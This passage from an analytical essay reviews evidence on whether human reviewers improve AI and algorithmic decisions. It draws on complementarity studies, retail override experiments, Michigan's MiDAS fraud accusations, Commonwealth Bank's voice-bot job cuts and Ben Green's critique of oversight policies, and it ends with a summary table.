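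The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to support agents than to inspectors. It found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for designs that give each the work it does well, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Another common design compares an AI partner with a human one. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either a person or an AI agent. The teams with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker and better text, while the human-only teams produced better images. This comparison helps a firm decide whether to replace a colleague with an AI, but it does not measure whether the remaining person corrects the AI's mistakes.

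### Why a better AI may not make a better team

In theory, a reviewer who weighs all the evidence correctly can only gain from seeing the AI's output, but real reviewers may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a casting is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a photograph makes an inspector 80% sure that it is faulty. The AI has analysed the same photograph and also gives 80%. If it has found nothing the inspector missed, the correct probability is still 80%. An inspector who treats the AI's result as independent evidence multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1, and becomes 94% sure.

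The inspector then runs a finger over the surface and feels no crack, a result eight times as likely with a sound casting as with a faulty one. The inspector should now put the chance of a fault at 33%, but double counting raises the estimate to 67%, so the inspector scraps a casting that is probably sound.

Economists call the mistake of counting overlapping evidence twice correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how it affects a team. As an AI improves, it may reach one level of ability at which it can help a reviewer who makes this mistake, and another at which it can replace them. The team can outperform both the reviewer and the AI alone only if the first level is lower than the second and the AI's ability lies between them. This range narrows as the AI's evidence overlaps more with the reviewer's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation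 Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds that when the overlap is high, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate, because it gives the reviewer more evidence to count twice.

These results describe a mathematical model of a reviewer, but they suggest that a reviewer should have evidence the AI lacks. An inspector who can pick up the part, or a support agent who can phone the customer, has more to add than someone who sees only the same photograph or message as the AI.

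Laziness may do as much damage as double counting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters given a better AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

### Different mistakes that are hard to exploit

People can help a stronger AI only if they are right on some of the cases it gets wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often this happens, using questions on factual knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, while the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A system that used confidence scores to choose between the two answers was right on 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

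*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks on which people and AI were more evenly matched. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of 3,957 questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. Adding a second AI model offered a smaller potential gain, and two models made more similar mistakes than people and a model did. This is a good reason to keep a human reviewer even when a second AI is cheaper.

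The methods that Shi and colleagues tested captured almost none of this potential. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence signals and models, even the best routing policy for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

Showing people the AI's answers seemed to make them less useful as a check on its errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason, were right 20.6% of the time. The assisted groups did better on questions that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7% with assistance and 62.5% without. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that reviewers' accuracy had fallen by almost half on the questions the model got wrong. The comparison is observational, so other differences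 between the groups may have contributed, and the participants were online workers rather than specialists.

Pooling separate judgements may work better than asking one person to review AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written medical cases, in which groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone because their errors partly cancelled out. An industrial firm could do the same for a few expensive decisions, such as whether to shut down a turbine, by asking two engineers to judge before they see the AI's answer, but doing this for every casting would cost too much.

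As AI models improve, they will outperform human reviewers on more tasks, and more services will resemble the experiments in which human involvement made results worse. The exceptions should be cases where the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. Companies have tested this outside the laboratory.

### Overrides in retail

Several companies have randomly ignored or blocked their employees' overrides of the AI. These experiments compare the AI alone with the AI plus a person, under real conditions and with money at stake.

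Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with an American car parts retailer whose algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal from shops. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random. According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

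*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) reports, however, that the buyers raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market. New products have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers hear from suppliers how well these products are selling through car dealers. The overall result was negative because most of the products were older.

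A later experiment at a spare-parts chain gave people a different role. Buyers could change the demand forecast, which the algorithm then used to decide how much to stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. It seems sensible to have people contribute what they know and let the algorithm do the calculations. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the change of role may not be the whole explanation.

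Buyers' changes to the forecasts helped some products far more than others. According to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, the most profitable fifth of 17,476 products accounted for about 97% of the net benefit, so the chain could have kept nearly all of it by asking buyers to review only that fifth. The changes reduced profits on some less profitable products. Buyers adjusted the forecasts for about 80% of established products, but the average forecast error for these products barely changed. For new products, the squared error fell by about 60%.

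### Blocking bad overrides at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets discounts and category managers can increase them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested these overrides in two experiments. Before each experiment, they used the algorithm's forecasts to predict how much profit margin an override would gain or lose.

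The first experiment covered about 33,000 products and only the half of the overrides predicted to be worse. Blocking these overrides raised profit on the affected items by 237% over 15 days. The increase was so large partly because the managers' prices were losing money on some of the items, so profit started from a low base. The managers gave each product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could adjust it to local demand.

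In the second experiment, which covered about 650,000 products, blocking every override had no significant effect on profit. When Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by predicted quality, blocking the better half reduced profit. Human judgement therefore helped in some cases and did harm in others, and the firm could partly predict which.

These experiments lasted about two weeks. Managers sometimes cut a price to clear stock before fashions change, and the benefit might appear only at the end of the season, so some overrides may have been better than they looked.

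An industrial service could use the same idea to check its reviewers' decisions. If a planner postpones a repair and, judging by the firm's records, such postponements usually end badly, the system could ask a second planner to confirm. It shouldn't simply block the decision, because a failed pump, unlike an overpriced dress, can hurt someone.

### Packing boxes and forecasting demand

Overrides can also provide information about the algorithm. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some had a better solution, and others found the instructions too awkward to follow exactly.

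Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicts when a worker will switch to a larger box and adjusts its instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, the switching rate for packages the algorithm targeted fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their packing time fell by 4.5%. The trial shows that a firm can gain from studying overrides instead of forbidding them, but it didn't test whether workers improve on the algorithm.

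Demand forecasts are unusually easy to study because a firm can keep the computer's original forecast and the planner's revised version, then compare both with actual sales. The comparison is imperfect because a shop can't sell more than it ordered. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, particularly large ones, while upward changes were more likely to reduce accuracy. An older study of more than 60,000 forecasts, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that small changes often reduced accuracy.

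Fildes and colleagues found little evidence that planners made good use of information the computer lacked. The car-parts buyers may have done better because they had a specific source of information about specific products, while many planners adjust whatever looks wrong. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, supports this explanation. Managers there improved forecasts when historical data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when they were under pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives.

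According to McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, managers react more strongly to errors in AI forecasts than to errors in traditional ones, even when both perform equally well. A firm that replaces its old forecasting software with a better AI could therefore end up with more unnecessary overrides.

Like a buyer with a new product, a maintenance planner who knows that technicians rebuilt a pump last week has information that is not yet in the records. A planner's feeling that 40 days sounds better than 35 probably adds nothing.

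### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without any human review. The penalty could be 400% of the disputed amount, and the state could take it from a person's wages and tax refunds.

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency's first review of its own decisions covered 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and others reported this result as a 93% error rate. According to a document on the Maryland General Assembly's website, 85% of a larger group of 40,195 fully automated decisions were wrong.

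Staff had been involved to some extent in other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, partway through its review of these cases, the agency had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 (47.5%). The completed review reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases in total (WKAR, 2017). If that total included the 40,195 automated decisions, about 45% of the rest were wrong, close to the interim figure.

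Staff involvement may not explain why the share of wrong accusations was 45% rather than 85%. The agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, and the cases they handled may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The figures also cover only cases that ended in an accusation, so they leave out any that staff dismissed.

These two problems make it impossible to work out the staff's catch rate. Suppose MiDAS was wrong in 85 of every 100 cases it sent to staff, and staff approved all 15 correct accusations. For 45% of the final accusations to be wrong, staff would have had to let through about 12 false ones and stop 73, a catch rate of 86%. If instead only 45% of the cases that reached staff were wrong, staff could have approved every one and produced the same result. The review also left out people who had appealed, who may have had the clearest evidence of their innocence.

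Staff involvement did not prevent the agency from making thousands of false accusations. In 72% of the staff-involved cases that it reversed, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages. Averaging can make someone who earned good money in January and lost their job in February look as if they were still earning in March. Even a careful reviewer can't detect this error from the averages alone.

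The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and staff now have to review every accusation. In 2021, a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people still called every day with similar problems. That is one lawyer's experience, but it suggests that human review does not correct faulty data. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

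### Commonwealth Bank's reversal

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

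The bank's own figure looks like weak support for the cuts. If each call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, or roughly nine full-time jobs. The case shows that a firm can badly misjudge how much work an AI has taken over, and that staff and their union may notice the mistake first.

The bank's reversal of its job cuts is weak evidence about errors. The bank published no comparison of wrong answers from the bot and from staff, and it did not reverse its use of AI. Union pressure may also have influenced the decision. Firms that replaced staff without trouble are less likely to make the news, so a list of such reversals can't show how often replacement fails.

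### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, which people mostly cannot do. Reviewers often follow bad advice and override good advice.

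Green then argues that an oversight rule that doesn't work legitimises flawed algorithms. An agency that could not otherwise defend an unreliable algorithm can point to the person who checks it. This gives the public a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it.

He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this case before the agency could use the algorithm.

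The Michigan case fits part of his argument well. Requiring staff to review every accusation was an obvious reform, but it did not resolve whether the state should use such a system to look for fraud at all, or whether staff had the information to catch the system's mistakes.

One reply is that Green's first step is too general. The car-parts buyers improved on an algorithm for new products, and some of Zalando's managers improved on one for prices. Oversight can work if the reviewer has relevant knowledge and the power to use it, much as Sterz and colleagues' conditions suggest. These cases weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they strengthen Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have known which overrides would help without testing them.

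In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this. He borrows methods that democracies use to control officials they don't fully trust. For example, overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and sometimes decide in groups. These measures would cost more than a single reviewer, so they are better suited to decisions about people than to decisions about castings.

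Some people value oversight for reasons besides accuracy. A person accused of fraud may want someone to listen to an explanation, and a customer may want someone who can make an exception. These are good reasons to provide a human contact, but they don't justify an unreliable system, and the contact is no use if they can't change the outcome.

Green's remedy also needs evidence, because no study has yet shown that oversight boards lower error rates. Public approval could become a formality, just as individual review can.

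His warning applies to industry too. Inspectors are easier to test than a welfare agency's staff, so a manufacturer has much less excuse for telling customers that "an inspector checks every part" without having measured what share of defects its inspectors catch.

### The evidence by setting and baseline

In the table, "better" and "worse" refer to the result with a person and an AI together, compared with the baseline.

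| Study | Setting | Baseline | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments | People alone | g = +0.64 | Better |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Same experiments | Better of the two | g = −0.23 | Worse |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Generative AI | People alone | g = +0.53 | Better |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Generative AI | Better of the two | g = −0.35 | Worse |
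| Max Planck Society | Pooled medical diagnoses | People alone and AI alone | More accurate than either | Better |
| Xu and colleagues | Knowledge and deception questions | AI alone | +0.4 points | Almost no change |
| Shi and colleagues | Tasks in overseeing AI | Better of the two | −0.3 points on average | Almost no change |
| Senoner and colleagues | Circuit boards, AI score only | AI alone | −7.0 points of balanced accuracy | Worse |
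| Senoner and colleagues | Circuit boards, score and heatmap | AI alone | +0.7 points of balanced accuracy | Slightly better |
| *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* | Removing car parts from shops | AI alone | −5.77% profitability | Worse, but better for new products |
| *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* | Forecasts for stocking spare parts | AI alone | +4.92% profitability | Better |
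| Huelden and colleagues | Fashion prices, all overrides | AI alone | No significant change in profit | Unclear; good and bad overrides differ |
| Fildes and colleagues | Demand forecasts | Computer's forecast | Improvement for just over half of products | Mixed |
| Alibaba's chat experiment | Customer service chats suitable for AI | People alone | Ratings 0.41 points lower, chats about 15% shorter | Worse ratings, faster service |
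| Michigan's reviews | Fraud accusations | Automated decisions, not a matched group | About 45% wrong with staff, 85% without | Unknown |
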